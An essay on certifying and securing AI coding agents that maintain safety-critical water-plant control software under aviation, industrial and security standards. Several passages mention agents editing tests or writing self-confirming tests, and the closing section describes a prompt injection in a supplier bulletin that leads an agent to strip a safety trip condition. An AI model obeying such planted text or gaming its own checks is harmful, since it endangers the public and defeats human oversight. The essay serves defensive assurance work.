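A test that disconnects the sensor and confirms that the pump stops checks the product, whoever wrote the code. A record that a trained programmer followed the coding standard supports an inference about the programmer, because people who work this way tend to make few mistakes, including mistakes that no test looked for. That inference draws on decades of experience with human programmers, and nobody has comparable experience with agents.

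| Requirement | What it is mainly evidence about | Does it transfer to an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration control | The product | Yes, unchanged |
| Requirements-based tests | The product | Yes, unchanged |
| Problem reporting | The product and the process | Yes, if it also covers the agent's conduct |
| Traceability | The product | Yes, if someone else checks the links |
| Structural coverage | The tests | Yes, as a search for unexplained code, not as a score |
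| Independence | The checking | Yes, after deciding what makes two agents separate |
| Process records | The author | Partly, as logs of what the agent did |
| Staff records | The author | No, except for the people who supervise |

Configuration control labels every version of every item, so reviewers know which code a test result belongs to, and it keeps unauthorized programs off the equipment. It works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The agent's model version, instructions and permissions should also be controlled items. To rebuild and retest the program in ten years, the utility will need the code, the tests and the compiler. It won't need to rerun the agent, whose model the vendor may have retired by then, just as it wouldn't need a human programmer to write the code again.

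Problem reporting requires someone to record each deficiency and then fix it, mitigate it or justify leaving it. The duty begins no later than when the developers establish the baseline on which approval will rest. Before then, an agent, like a programmer, may break a test and repair it within a minute without reporting it. But reports should also cover process violations, such as an agent editing a test it was told not to change. A manager can correct a programmer by talking to them, whereas correcting an agent means changing its instructions, permissions or model, which weakens the evidence already gathered about it.

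Tracing requirements to code can reveal both omissions and additions. A requirement without code suggests that something is missing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly. The links are laborious to maintain and easy to get wrong, and *CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype tool to automate the job. An agent could produce a complete set of links in minutes, but some could be wrong. For example, it might link "trip on a sensor fault" to the line that computes the trip, even though that line no longer mentions the sensor, and the table would still have no gaps. Somebody other than the agent should therefore check every link that involves the trip rule, and a sample of the rest, against the code.

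Human developers leave process records such as minutes, checklists and signatures, which quality assurance staff usually sample. An agent's harness can log every file the agent opened and every command it ran, so a program can check the entire record, for instance to confirm that the agent never wrote to the test folder. In this respect the agent's record is better than a person's, but it does not show that the agent understood the hazard. The agent's written explanation of a choice is more generated text, which may not describe what led to the choice. A clean log is also weak evidence about the next job, since the same agent can produce a different patch from the same instructions.

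DO-178C does not cover staff qualifications, although IEC 61508 requires competent people and most companies keep training records. An agent has no equivalent of these qualifications. Ten years of sound work by an engineer suggests good judgment in unfamiliar situations, but a vendor's list of the agent's past tasks is evidence only about those tasks, and often about an earlier model. Training records are still useful evidence about the people who write the requirements and approve the changes.

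### Who writes the tests

The chlorine controller's trip rule shows why the source of tests matters. The rule is (A AND B) OR C, where A is "level high", B is "pump running" and C is "sensor fault". For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. The pairs can share tests, so four tests are enough.

| Test | A: level high | B: pump running | C: sensor fault | Correct result |
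|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Trip |
| 2 | False | True | False | No trip |
| 3 | True | False | False | No trip |
| 4 | False | True | True | Trip |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of A, tests 1 and 3 the effect of B, and tests 2 and 4 the effect of C.

Suppose an agent accidentally drops C while installing the patch, leaving A AND B, and then chooses its tests from its own code. The code has only two conditions, so tests 1, 2 and 3 are enough for 100% MC/DC, the coverage required for aircraft flight controls. All three pass, and the agent correctly reports full coverage. But the controller no longer responds to a failed sensor. Its output is wrong for three of the eight possible combinations of conditions, including the one in test 4, where the pump is running and the sensor has failed without showing a high level. A tester working from the requirement would have included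 test 4, and the program would have failed it.

DO-178C guards against this by measuring coverage only over tests that come from the requirements. This reveals code that no requirement explains. If the agent had added "AND NOT maintenance mode" to the rule, the requirements-based tests would never have switched maintenance mode on, and the MC/DC report would have shown a gap. Statement and decision coverage would have missed it. No form of coverage can find a missing condition, because there is no code to leave uncovered. Coverage is also a poor measure of overall test quality. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites earlier research in which coverage did not correlate strongly with the ability to find faults once the researchers controlled for the number of tests.

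The coding agent should not write or alter the tests that decide whether its patch is acceptable. In the chlorine example, someone else should use the new requirement to change the old 10-second test to 30 seconds before the agent starts. The agent can still write extra tests for its own use.

Working from the requirement does not help if the agent misreads it. Suppose the agent overlooks the word "valid" in "no valid reading for 30 seconds" and writes code that restarts the timer whenever any message arrives. Its test unplugs the sensor, and the pump correctly stops after 30 seconds. But if an attacker sends a constant stream of forged messages, each one restarts the timer even though the library rejects it, so the pump never stops. The test misses this error because the agent based both the code and the test on the same misreading. A second reader might notice the word "valid" and think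 of testing with invalid messages.

### When one model writes and another reviews

EASA and FAA describe independence as a way to reduce the errors that could occur when the "same person or tool" both performs and checks a step. On a plain reading, another company's model would be an independent checker, but a second session of the same model would not, because it is the same tool. The two companies' models may still have learned from much of the same public code and miss some of the same errors.

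Sion and April tested how much it helps to separate the tester from the builder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications, five times each, and wrote tests for them. The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85.1%. Tests by the same model in a fresh session, without the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. Tests by another provider's model, GPT-5.5, also caught 85.1%. The fresh session's tests did better than the builder's on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34.

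This seems to suggest that a new session matters more than a new model, but the same-model tester never had to catch a mistake that its own model had made, which is where shared blind spots would matter most. The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so every fault came from the researchers or from other models. The study is good evidence that a fresh session fills gaps in the builder's tests, but it cannot show that such a session would notice the missing word "valid". Its comparison of providers is also weak because it used only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effect of the provider from the effect of the model's ability.

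The order of work had only a small effect on how many faults testers caught. Same-model testers who saw only the specification caught 90.6% of the faults, and those who also saw the code from the start caught 93.7%. But the researchers had deliberately left some points in one specification vague, and same-model testers who began with the specification alone often asked about two of them. Those who saw the code from the start never did. For a utility, a question such as "does an empty message count as a reading?" may be more useful than catching one more fault.

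Independent tests also raise false alarms. The tests that caught 95.4% of the faults would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. The main cause was a defect in the researchers' test equipment, which ran some tests wrongly. Fixing it reduced the number of runs affected to eight. In one run the builder pointed out the problem and left its code unchanged. A person has to settle such disputes, because an agent that may overrule any test it disagrees with has no independent check.

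A reviewing agent should be free from the builder's control as well as separate from it. Sion and April adapt an IEEE standard for human organisations, under which the checker should not depend on the producer for management or money. For agents, this means that the builder's harness must not start, configure or stop the reviewer, and that nobody rewards the reviewer when the builder succeeds. Two different models in one automated loop that runs until every check passes would not meet this condition.

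For a function like the chlorine trip, a person who knows the plant should write or approve the requirements-based tests, and reviewing agents can supplement that work. Fresh-session review alone is easier to defend if the software's failure would cause only inconvenience.

### The regulators' own test of a substitute

Aviation regulators have already considered what would make another method as good as DO-178C. In 2019 the FAA and EASA set up a task force with industry. The task force reduced DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware to 20 criteria. Each has a goal, the reason for it and a list of points to check, graded by safety level. These reasons partly fill the gap that Holloway and Graydon found. The task force tried the criteria on ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

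Meeting the criteria does not amount to approval. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) sets out a process in which a working group assesses a standard and lists its gaps, and a feasibility study and pilot projects follow before the regulators write any guidance. The regulators do not expect to use the criteria to certify individual products. The criteria apply only to published standards and methods, so a vendor's private workflow is not eligible.

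The criteria expressly exclude AI and machine learning, whose challenges "go far beyond" this kind of assurance. The exclusion is probably meant for learned components inside the aircraft, since a patch written by an agent is ordinary code, but the text contains no distinction between the two.

A utility can still use the criteria as a checklist. An agent can easily meet some of them, such as unique labels for every version. The planning criterion is harder because it requires a process that every team member would apply in the same way. Another criterion covers functions that arise during development rather than from the system requirements. Developers must agree on these with the people responsible for the system and its safety. Suppose the agent makes the controller reuse the last good chlorine reading whenever a message is late. This would prevent many unnecessary stops, but it could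 also hide a dead sensor. The agent has to report the addition as a new function, and the hazard study has to cover it before anyone accepts the patch.

The criterion for tools requires the developer either to qualify the tool or to have an independent means of detecting any error it could introduce. Qualifying the tool means showing that people can trust its output without checking it. A buyer who relies on independent detection instead has to check all of the agent's work thoroughly enough to catch any such error, which uses up much of the time the agent would save.

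## Evidence about the tool: qualification rules and learned agents

DO-330, the companion to DO-178C on software tools, sets out what a team must show before it can trust a tool's output without checking it. Its committee wanted to encourage tools, which can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee required a tool to be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. It is fair to ask the same of an AI agent. A water utility could also use DO-330, which is open to any industry that first defines which tools need qualification and how strictly.

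### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Many tools are exempt because somebody verifies their output. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, lists compilers among the tools that need no qualification, even though every project depends on one. Testing the finished program verifies the compiler's output. A vendor can fairly compare a coding agent with a compiler, as long as somebody other than the agent writes the tests.

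DO-178C sorts the remaining tools by what an error in the tool could do:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the software, so they could insert an error. The usual example is a generator that turns diagrams into source code.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could only miss an error, but whose results the team also uses to justify skipping other work. An analyser that rules out numerical overflow falls here if the team then drops some of its tests.
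- Criterion 3 covers tools that could only miss an error and that replace nothing beyond the check they perform, such as a program that checks code against a coding standard.

The criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from 1, the strictest, to 5. The levels below follow the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

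| Type of tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Most tools are TQL-5, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about how the tool was built. The user writes tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for the project, and checks that they are complete. The user then tests the tool against them in the environment where it will run and considers whether any of its known problems matter.

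TQL-4 adds a description of every function in the tool, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description. From TQL-3 upwards, building the tool is much like building aircraft software, with detailed design requirements, code reviews and structural coverage. The required coverage rises from statement coverage at TQL-3 to MC/DC at TQL-1, which has 76 objectives.

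A tool is qualified only for a particular project. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a vendor should call a tool "qualifiable" until a project has qualified it, because some objectives depend on the project's environment. A brochure that describes an agent as "DO-330 qualified" is therefore wrong.

### Tool rules for industrial plant and cars

The chlorine controller would come under IEC 61508, which puts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable program. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as an agent that writes patches, produce output that can end up in the program, directly or indirectly.

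For T2 and T3 tools, the utility needs documentation that defines the tool's behaviour, and an assessment of how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented, from validation tests, a history of successful use in similar work, or both. If that evidence is missing, the utility must control the effects of the tool's faults another way, such as by checking the tool's output.

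ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) based on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss an error in a safety-related item, and how likely the team is to prevent or detect the error. A tool that cannot affect safety, or whose errors the team would very probably catch, is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. A medium chance of catching them gives TCL2, and a lower chance gives TCL3. The standard lists four methods for qualifying tools at TCL2 and TCL3: experience from earlier use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation, and development under a safety standard. For the most critical functions, it recommends the last two over the others.

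Checking a tool's output lowers the level the car industry's standard assigns to the tool, and can remove the need for qualification under DO-330. IEC 61508 does not change the tool's class because of such checks, but allows them to compensate for missing evidence. The standards also differ in what they mean by "qualification". The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that IEC 61508 uses the word for a level of quality that a tool must reach before use, so a buyer should ask which standard a vendor's certificate refers to.

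### One agent, three arrangements

For comparison, treat the chlorine controller as level B software, with an agent making the library patch and the timeout change.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only proposes the patch. Engineers review it against the requirements, and testers run tests they wrote themselves. Because people verify everything the agent produces, DO-330 does not require the agent to be qualified.

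Next, the agent also writes the tests. Engineers still read the patch, but they accept the tests unread. A vendor could argue that TQL-5 is enough because people have verified the patch and the tests fall under criterion 3, but this works only if the tests are a separate check. Pothon explains that when one tool both produces an output and verifies it, the team has to guard against a single error that affects both functions. Overlooking the word "valid" in the timeout requirement was such an error, because it made both the code and the test wrong. Without some protection against this, the agent's tests don't independently verify its patch, so the patch comes under criterion 1 and the level rises to TQL-2. Having a different agent write the tests would strengthen the vendor's argument, although two models can miss the same error.

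In the final case, the agent also approves the change, and nobody else looks at the patch or the tests. Criterion 1 now clearly applies, but the level is still TQL-2 because DO-330 has no special grade for a tool that replaces the last human check. Qualification also could not transfer responsibility to the agent. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, no matter how they created the evidence.

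| What the agent does | DO-330, for level B software | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a patch, and people verify all of it | No qualification | T3, with output checks making up for missing evidence | TCL1, so no qualification |
| Also writes the tests, which nobody checks | TQL-5 at best, TQL-2 without protection against shared errors | T3, with only the patch review to fall back on | TCL2 or TCL3 |
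| Also approves the change | TQL-2 | T3, with nothing to fall back on | TCL3 |

Under these rules, most of the extra burden comes from letting the agent take over the tests. This adds more than letting the agent approve its own work, although a utility may regard it as a minor convenience by comparison.

### Does a learned agent fit the rules?

Qualification assumes that somebody can state what the tool should do. This is easy for a coding-standard checker, which should report a violation when code breaks a particular rule. A utility can write similar requirements for an agent with a very narrow task, such as "change the timeout to the approved value and alter no other line", and test them by comparing two files. "Fix the flaw without making the plant less safe" is much harder to specify, because it covers flaws that nobody has seen yet, and what counts as safe differs from one flaw to the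 next. At TQL-4 and above, the requirements must also describe everything the tool can do and, in general, how it should respond when something goes wrong, and nobody could write such a description for a language model.

Engineers can make a language model's output repeatable. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually picks one partly at random, so the same problem report can produce two different patches. The operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable piece. Rounding differences between runs on shared hardware can still change the choice when two pieces are almost equally probable. Engineers can remove those differences too, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

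Aviation rules have at times allowed a tool's output to vary. The 1992 version of DO-178 allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In a 2003 order, the FAA told its staff to interpret this less strictly and accept variation if the team could show that every possible output from a given input was correct.

Removing the randomness from an agent's output does not supply the missing specification. An agent might correctly patch 200 old faults, with identical results on every run, and still fail on a new report that describes a fault in slightly different words. Repeatability would only ensure that it failed the same way each time it was given that report. A code generator follows translation rules. Its developers write down and review each rule, then test it on a few representative diagrams. Those tests are also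 evidence about other diagrams of the same kind, because the same rule applies to them. Nobody knows which problem reports an agent will treat as the same kind. A large trial can still estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but qualification under DO-330 depends on knowing what the tool will do.

TQL-1 to TQL-4 also require records of how developers built the tool. The harness maker could supply these for the harness, which is an ordinary program, but the model learned its skills in training, so no design document explains how it handles timeouts. If the model comes from another company, it would probably count as an external component under DO-330. At TQL-1, tests must exercise every function the tool uses from an external component, which is impossible without a list of those functions.

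TQL-5 avoids much of this because it treats the tool as a black box. A utility could try to qualify an agent at TQL-5 for a narrow checking task, such as confirming that a patch changes only the communications library. But a short script could do the same job and would be far easier to qualify.

For more ambitious uses, Pothon describes a route from TQL-5 to TQL-4 based on service history, the record of a tool's past operation. The team records how the tool performs and can propose dropping other checks that never find an error. For an agent, that record would have to come from a single, unchanged version.

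### When the supplier changes the model

A team can reuse a qualified tool on another project without further work if the version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the new project needs no stricter level. If only the environment changes, for example because the team buys new workstations, the team can reassess the tool without the developer's help. The team has to show that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one where it runs, and then review its own tests. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis identifies what the team has to verify again.

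That analysis can save a lot of work for a conventional tool. If a new version of a code checker changes only the layout of its reports, most of the old evidence still applies. But a new language model may differ from the old one in billions of parameters, and nobody can reliably say which behaviours are unaffected, so the whole trial has to be repeated. Similarly, IEC 61508 allows evidence about an earlier version to support a new one only if the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults that are unknown, which would be hard to show for a language model.

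This makes frequent updates burdensome. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks and the utility's trial takes five, the utility can rely on a tested agent for only three weeks in every eight. It might instead skip the trial or keep using results from an older model.

A supplier that hosts the model can also change the model, its built-in instructions or its safety filters while keeping the same product name, so the customer may not notice. Running a fixed set of test tasks before each job would reveal some of these changes but could easily miss a subtle one. It is safer to require in the contract that the supplier keep a dated version available, or to run the model on the utility's own computers. However, a frozen model keeps its old weaknesses while newer models improve.

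Memory can change an agent's behavior even when the model is frozen. If the agent's notes from last month's patch affect this month's patch, the utility is no longer using exactly the system it tested. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. It gives learning AI lower priority and expects methods for assuring its safety to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. A utility can avoid the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each job or by approving the notes as a new version.

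### Applying the rules to the agent's instructions

The standing instructions and policies that people write for an agent might meet these requirements even if the model cannot. Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to these documents. They don't change between runs, so a reviewer can check them even though the agent's behaviour is hard to predict.

Each document would have to link its claims to evidence, specify in advance what evidence is sufficient, and define when the document expires. For example, the chlorine agent's instructions might apply only to a named model, controller and library version. They would also name the test that shows the trip rule is intact and the person who must review the instructions when any of those versions changes. If the supplier updated the model, the instructions would expire and the agent would have to stop until that person had reviewed them.

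Few documents come close to this standard. Zietsman scored 34 real documents on seven principles, such as defining success and the limits of the task. Thirty-two scored below half marks, and none stated any condition under which it would need review.

The result is weak evidence that these documents are dangerous, because Zietsman designed the scale, the sample is small, and no data link low scores to failures. Every document in the sample would fall below the proposed pass mark for high-risk uses, which is six out of seven. Zietsman acknowledges that this could mean either that practice is poor or that the mark is too high.

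The paper also makes DO-330 sound stricter than Pothon's account does, though that account is its source for these rules. Zietsman writes that a change invalidates a tool's qualification by default and that a changed tool requires requalification. Pothon describes using an impact analysis to determine which checks, if any, the team has to repeat.

The larger weakness is that an agent can ignore or misread even a flawless document. Zietsman accepts this and claims only that stated expiry conditions give people a reason to look again. That is still useful, and a utility can add the conditions to an agent's instructions in an afternoon. But it should enforce them with software that prevents the agent from starting when a version number has changed.

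### What regulators and standards bodies are preparing

Most of the new work is about AI inside a product, such as a system that advises pilots, and much less is about AI that writes ordinary software.

| Document | Status | AI inside products, or AI that writes software? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Mainly AI inside products and operations |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; publication planned for the end of 2026 | AI inside products |
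| FAA roadmap | Plan from 2024, with no binding requirements | Both, but AI that writes software is a research topic |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Mainly AI inside road vehicles |
| ISO 22440 | Draft | Both, with an appendix on AI tools |

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposed set of AI rules. It covers data-driven AI (systems that learn from data) and deals with assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments as of September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a concept paper that extends its guidance to more types of AI and to operations with no person present.

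EASA (2026) made the clearest statement about tools in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA would exempt AI tools from qualification where somebody fully and independently verifies their output. Where people rely on unverified output in safety-related work, it calls for qualification at a level that matches the risk. This approach explicitly applies the principle behind DO-330 to AI. The paper does not explain how a learned tool could meet the existing objectives.

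ED-324, which EUROCAE is developing jointly with the American standards body SAE (as ARP6983), will not resolve that question either, because it covers aeronautical products that implement AI (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The standard is also late. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows an earlier target of 31 December 2025.

The ISO draft is more promising for buyers of coding agents. According to slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft's Appendix C covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. A vendor cannot meaningfully claim to comply with the appendix until it is final. An earlier ISO/IEC report, TR 5469 of 2024, already separates AI that runs in a safety-related system from AI used only to develop one.

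### Qualify the agent or qualify its checkers?

Practitioners disagree about whether anyone should try to qualify a language model. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres would instead label everything that AI generates and track whether somebody has reviewed it. One example that shows why is an agent's test for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail. It looks reasonable in a report and would count towards coverage.

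The FAA is more hopeful. In its roadmap, it suggests that language models trained on the industry's standards might automate software development, testing and traceability with more assurance than people achieve by hand. It also warns that the models may hallucinate, and it expects research to take three to six years to show whether using AI to assure safety is feasible. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says in a 2020 paper that DO-330 is less daunting than it looks and should not deter anyone from using tools, but it wrote the paper with conventional tools in mind.

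Seres has the stronger case for levels stricter than TQL-5. His employer, Astra Labs, sells software for AI-assisted assurance, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative he recommends. Agents have also become much more capable since his talk in September 2025. But the stricter levels require a complete list of functions and a development history, and greater capability does not provide either.

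A more practical course is to leave the agent unqualified and qualify the conventional tools that check its work. Pothon lists what the team has to consider when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one:

- whether the checker covers every verification objective that applies to the output
- whether the team has configured it correctly
- whether one error, perhaps in a shared library, could affect both tools
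- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker

In the chlorine example, the checkers could be a test runner, a coverage analyser, a script that compares the old and new files, and a proof tool for the trip rule. The agent should not be able to write to the machine they run on or change their settings. The first item on the list is the hardest to satisfy, because none of these tools can determine whether the longer timeout is safe.

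## Evidence of security practice: IEC 62443

Tool qualification deals with accidental errors by a tool. A utility also needs to know what happens when someone deliberately tries to make an agent do harm. For industrial plant, the usual reference on this is IEC 62443, a series of standards that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA) develop together. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Each part addresses a different kind of organisation, so a vendor's claim to "comply with IEC 62443" means little unless the vendor names the part.

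### Who has to do what

*IEC 62443 from the planner's and operator's point of view* (Niemann, 2025) sorts the parts of the standard by the organisations that use them. Six parts matter most for maintenance.

| Part | Main audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Asset owner, here the utility | The security programme for running the plant |
| 2-3 | Asset owner and product supplier | Guidance on managing patches |
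| 2-4 | Service provider | Installation and maintenance work for the owner |
| 3-3 | System integrator | Security functions of the whole control system |
| 4-1 | Product supplier | How the supplier develops and maintains its products |
| 4-2 | Product supplier | Security functions of one component, such as a controller |

Independent bodies, not IEC itself, issue IEC 62443 certificates, often under a scheme called ISASecure. *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that manufacturers can certify a component to Part 4-2 through ISASecure's Component Security Assurance. Another ISASecure certificate covers the development process in Part 4-1.

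### Zones, levels and essential functions

Under Part 3-2, which covers risk assessment, the utility and its integrator divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Conduits are the channels that carry permitted traffic between zones. The waterworks might have a control zone for the chlorine sensor, controller and pump, an engineering zone for the workstation that loads programs, and an office zone for everything else. A firewall lets programming traffic into the control zone only from that workstation.

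Each zone gets a target security level, which reflects the attacker it has to withstand. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to Part 4-2, describes the levels this way:

- Level 1 reduces the risk of casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 reduces the risk from attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 reduces the risk from attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems.
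- Level 4 reduces the risk from similarly skilled attackers with extensive resources and high motivation.

According to the literature Niemann cites, security level 2 suits plants without special security needs. A waterworks that expects hostile states to target it would aim for a higher level. Security levels have no fixed relation to safety integrity levels (SILs), which depend on the consequences of failure, so a SIL 2 function may well belong in a security level 3 zone.

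A product also has a capability level, the level it can reach if the owner configures it correctly. The installed plant has an achieved level. A product certificate covers only the capability level. A controller certified for level 3 will achieve much less if a technician leaves the default password in place.

The technical requirements come under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements:

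- identification and authentication, to establish who or what is connecting
- use control, to limit what each user may do
- system integrity, to prevent unauthorised changes
- data confidentiality, to keep information from outsiders
- restricted data flow, to block unnecessary traffic
- timely response to events, to detect and report violations
- resource availability, to keep the equipment working under attack

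Security measures must not interfere with an essential function, such as a safety trip, the control loop or the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. An expired certificate, for example, must not stop a chlorine pump. A buyer can test an agent against this rule by checking that an operator can still stop the pump at the panel while the agent is installing a patch, and that the controller still has a working program if somebody revokes the agent's credentials partway through the installation.

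### One agent in four roles

The series has no category for an AI agent, but a maintenance agent can fit four existing ones, sometimes all at once.

| The agent as | Part | Requirements that apply | What a certificate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with credentials | 3-3, 4-2 | Identity, permissions, audit records | The control system or controller can tell accounts apart and enforce their permissions |
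| A service provider's worker | 2-4 | Staff checks, training, remote access, backups | The provider has these processes and can offer them |
| Part of a supplier's development process | 4-1 | Secure workplace, code review, testing, update qualification | The supplier has a documented process and follows it |
| A software component | 4-2 | Login, input checks, logging, updates | The agent's own software has these functions |

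The IEC 62443 series counts people, software processes and devices as users, so an agent with an account is a user. But the certificate describes the controller, not the permissions the utility grants to the agent's account. A certified controller will reliably enforce those permissions even if they are unwise.

When a vendor's agent maintains the plant, the vendor is the service provider. Singapore Standards' *SS IEC 62443-2-4:2026* (2026) describes Part 2-4 as covering processes that providers "can offer" to the owner. A certified provider might therefore use its strictest remote-access procedure only for customers who ask for it, so the contract has to name the processes the utility wants.

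The controller's manufacturer might also use an agent to write the library patch. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to Part 4-1, lets suppliers review their work manually, automatically, or both. Under that wording, one agent could write the patch and another could review it. Part 4-1 applies to whoever develops and maintains a product, but not to the product's user. If the utility uses its own agent to modify its controller, nobody has a duty under Part 4-1, even though that part's rules fit the work best. The utility can still write those rules into its own procedures.

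As a software component, the agent consists of an ordinary harness and a model. The harness can meet most of Part 4-2. The requirement to validate the syntax, length and content of inputs is harder for the model to meet, because a malicious English sentence has the same syntax as a harmless one. Another requirement, "deterministic output", means that equipment should go to a preset state, such as "pump off", if an attack prevents normal operation. Despite its name, it doesn't concern whether a model repeats its answers.

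### Which requirements still work

| Requirement | Does it transfer to an agent? | What the buyer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted data flow | Unchanged | A list of every source the agent may read |
| Use control | Unchanged | Two human approvals for dangerous changes |
| Unique identity | Unchanged | The model and instruction versions behind the account |
| Qualification of security updates | Unchanged for the controller's software | A repeat trial when the agent itself changes |
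| Least privilege | Needs reinterpreting | Permissions for each job, not for a standing role |
| Audit records | Need reinterpreting | What the agent read before it acted |
| Verification testing | Needs reinterpreting | Documents with hidden instructions among the tests |
| Personnel checks | Lose their meaning | Checks on the people who can alter the agent |

Several of these requirements begin at a higher level than a buyer might expect. Under CENELEC's draft for components, a controller must identify other software at level 2 and above, but must identify each program uniquely only at level 3 and above. At level 2, the agent and a backup program could share an identity, so the log could not show which one changed the timeout. Dual approval is required only at level 4. The draft's example is a change to a set point in a critical process, which is very close to raising the chlorine timeout.

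Niemann notes that an owner can set different targets for individual requirements. The owner of a level 2 plant can therefore require unique identities and dual approval for the agent without paying for level 4 throughout. Both approvers should be people, because otherwise two copies of the same model could approve each other's work.

From level 2 up, the draft's least-privilege requirement covers all users, including software, but the matching acceptance criterion mentions only human users. An evaluator who followed the criterion literally could pass a controller without checking the agent's account. CENELEC may correct this before publication. Until then, a buyer should ask for the test results for software accounts.

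Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because its tasks vary so much. An engineer's role may stay the same for years, and colleagues would notice if an electrician started rewriting the trip logic. An agent might patch a library on Monday and edit control logic on Tuesday, and a standing role that covered both jobs would be too broad for either. The draft's guidance allows privileges to depend on the time, place and means of access, so a utility could follow the six-agency advice that credentials expire with the job. But many older controllers can only accept or refuse a complete program, so they can't let an agent change the timeout while protecting the trip rule. Something outside the controller has to enforce that limit.

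A typical audit record gives the time, the account, the type of event and the result. If an engineer made a change, a manager can ask them why. But an agent's explanation is unreliable evidence, so the utility also needs the harness's log of what the agent read and did.

Background checks look for debts, grudges or past dishonesty that might lead someone to misuse their access. These checks, like those under NERC's personnel rules, don't work on an agent because it has no personal background to examine, but an outsider can still give it a harmful instruction during a job. The checks are still useful for the vendor's staff, particularly anyone who can change the model or its instructions.

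Update qualification transfers well because it concerns the product. Part 4-1 requires a supplier to verify that a security update fixes the flaw, causes no regressions and does not conflict with safety or operational constraints. The utility should then test the update again. With the chlorine patch, for example, the supplier may never have tried the new library on a controller with a 10-second timeout.

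### A hidden instruction in a bulletin

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, for the agent to follow. Suppose the utility lets its agent edit the chlorine controller's program and load it from the engineering workstation. An attacker breaks into the library supplier's website and adds a line of white text on a white background to the security bulletin. In it, the attacker claims that the new version reports false sensor faults and instructs automated tools to remove the sensor-fault condition from any trip logic.

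The agent reads the bulletin, installs the patch, raises the timeout and shortens the trip rule to "level high AND pump running", so the controller no longer responds to a failed sensor. Yet every security control has worked:

1. The firewall passes the bulletin, because the utility allows downloads from this supplier.
2. The malware scanner finds no program code in the bulletin.
3. A signature check succeeds, if the attacker altered the text before the supplier signed it.
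4. The workstation and controller authenticate the agent, which really is the agent.
5. The permission check allows the edit, because the agent may edit the program.
6. The log accurately records what the agent did.

Authentication establishes who is acting, and zoning determines which routes data can take. This attacker needs neither a stolen identity nor a forbidden route, because the agent carries the instruction across the boundary and acts on it with its own valid permissions. The model receives the utility's orders and the bulletin as one sequence of text and cannot reliably treat only the orders as commands. A conventional database can store a customer's name strictly as data and never execute it, whatever the name contains. Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions, but they cannot guarantee that it always will.

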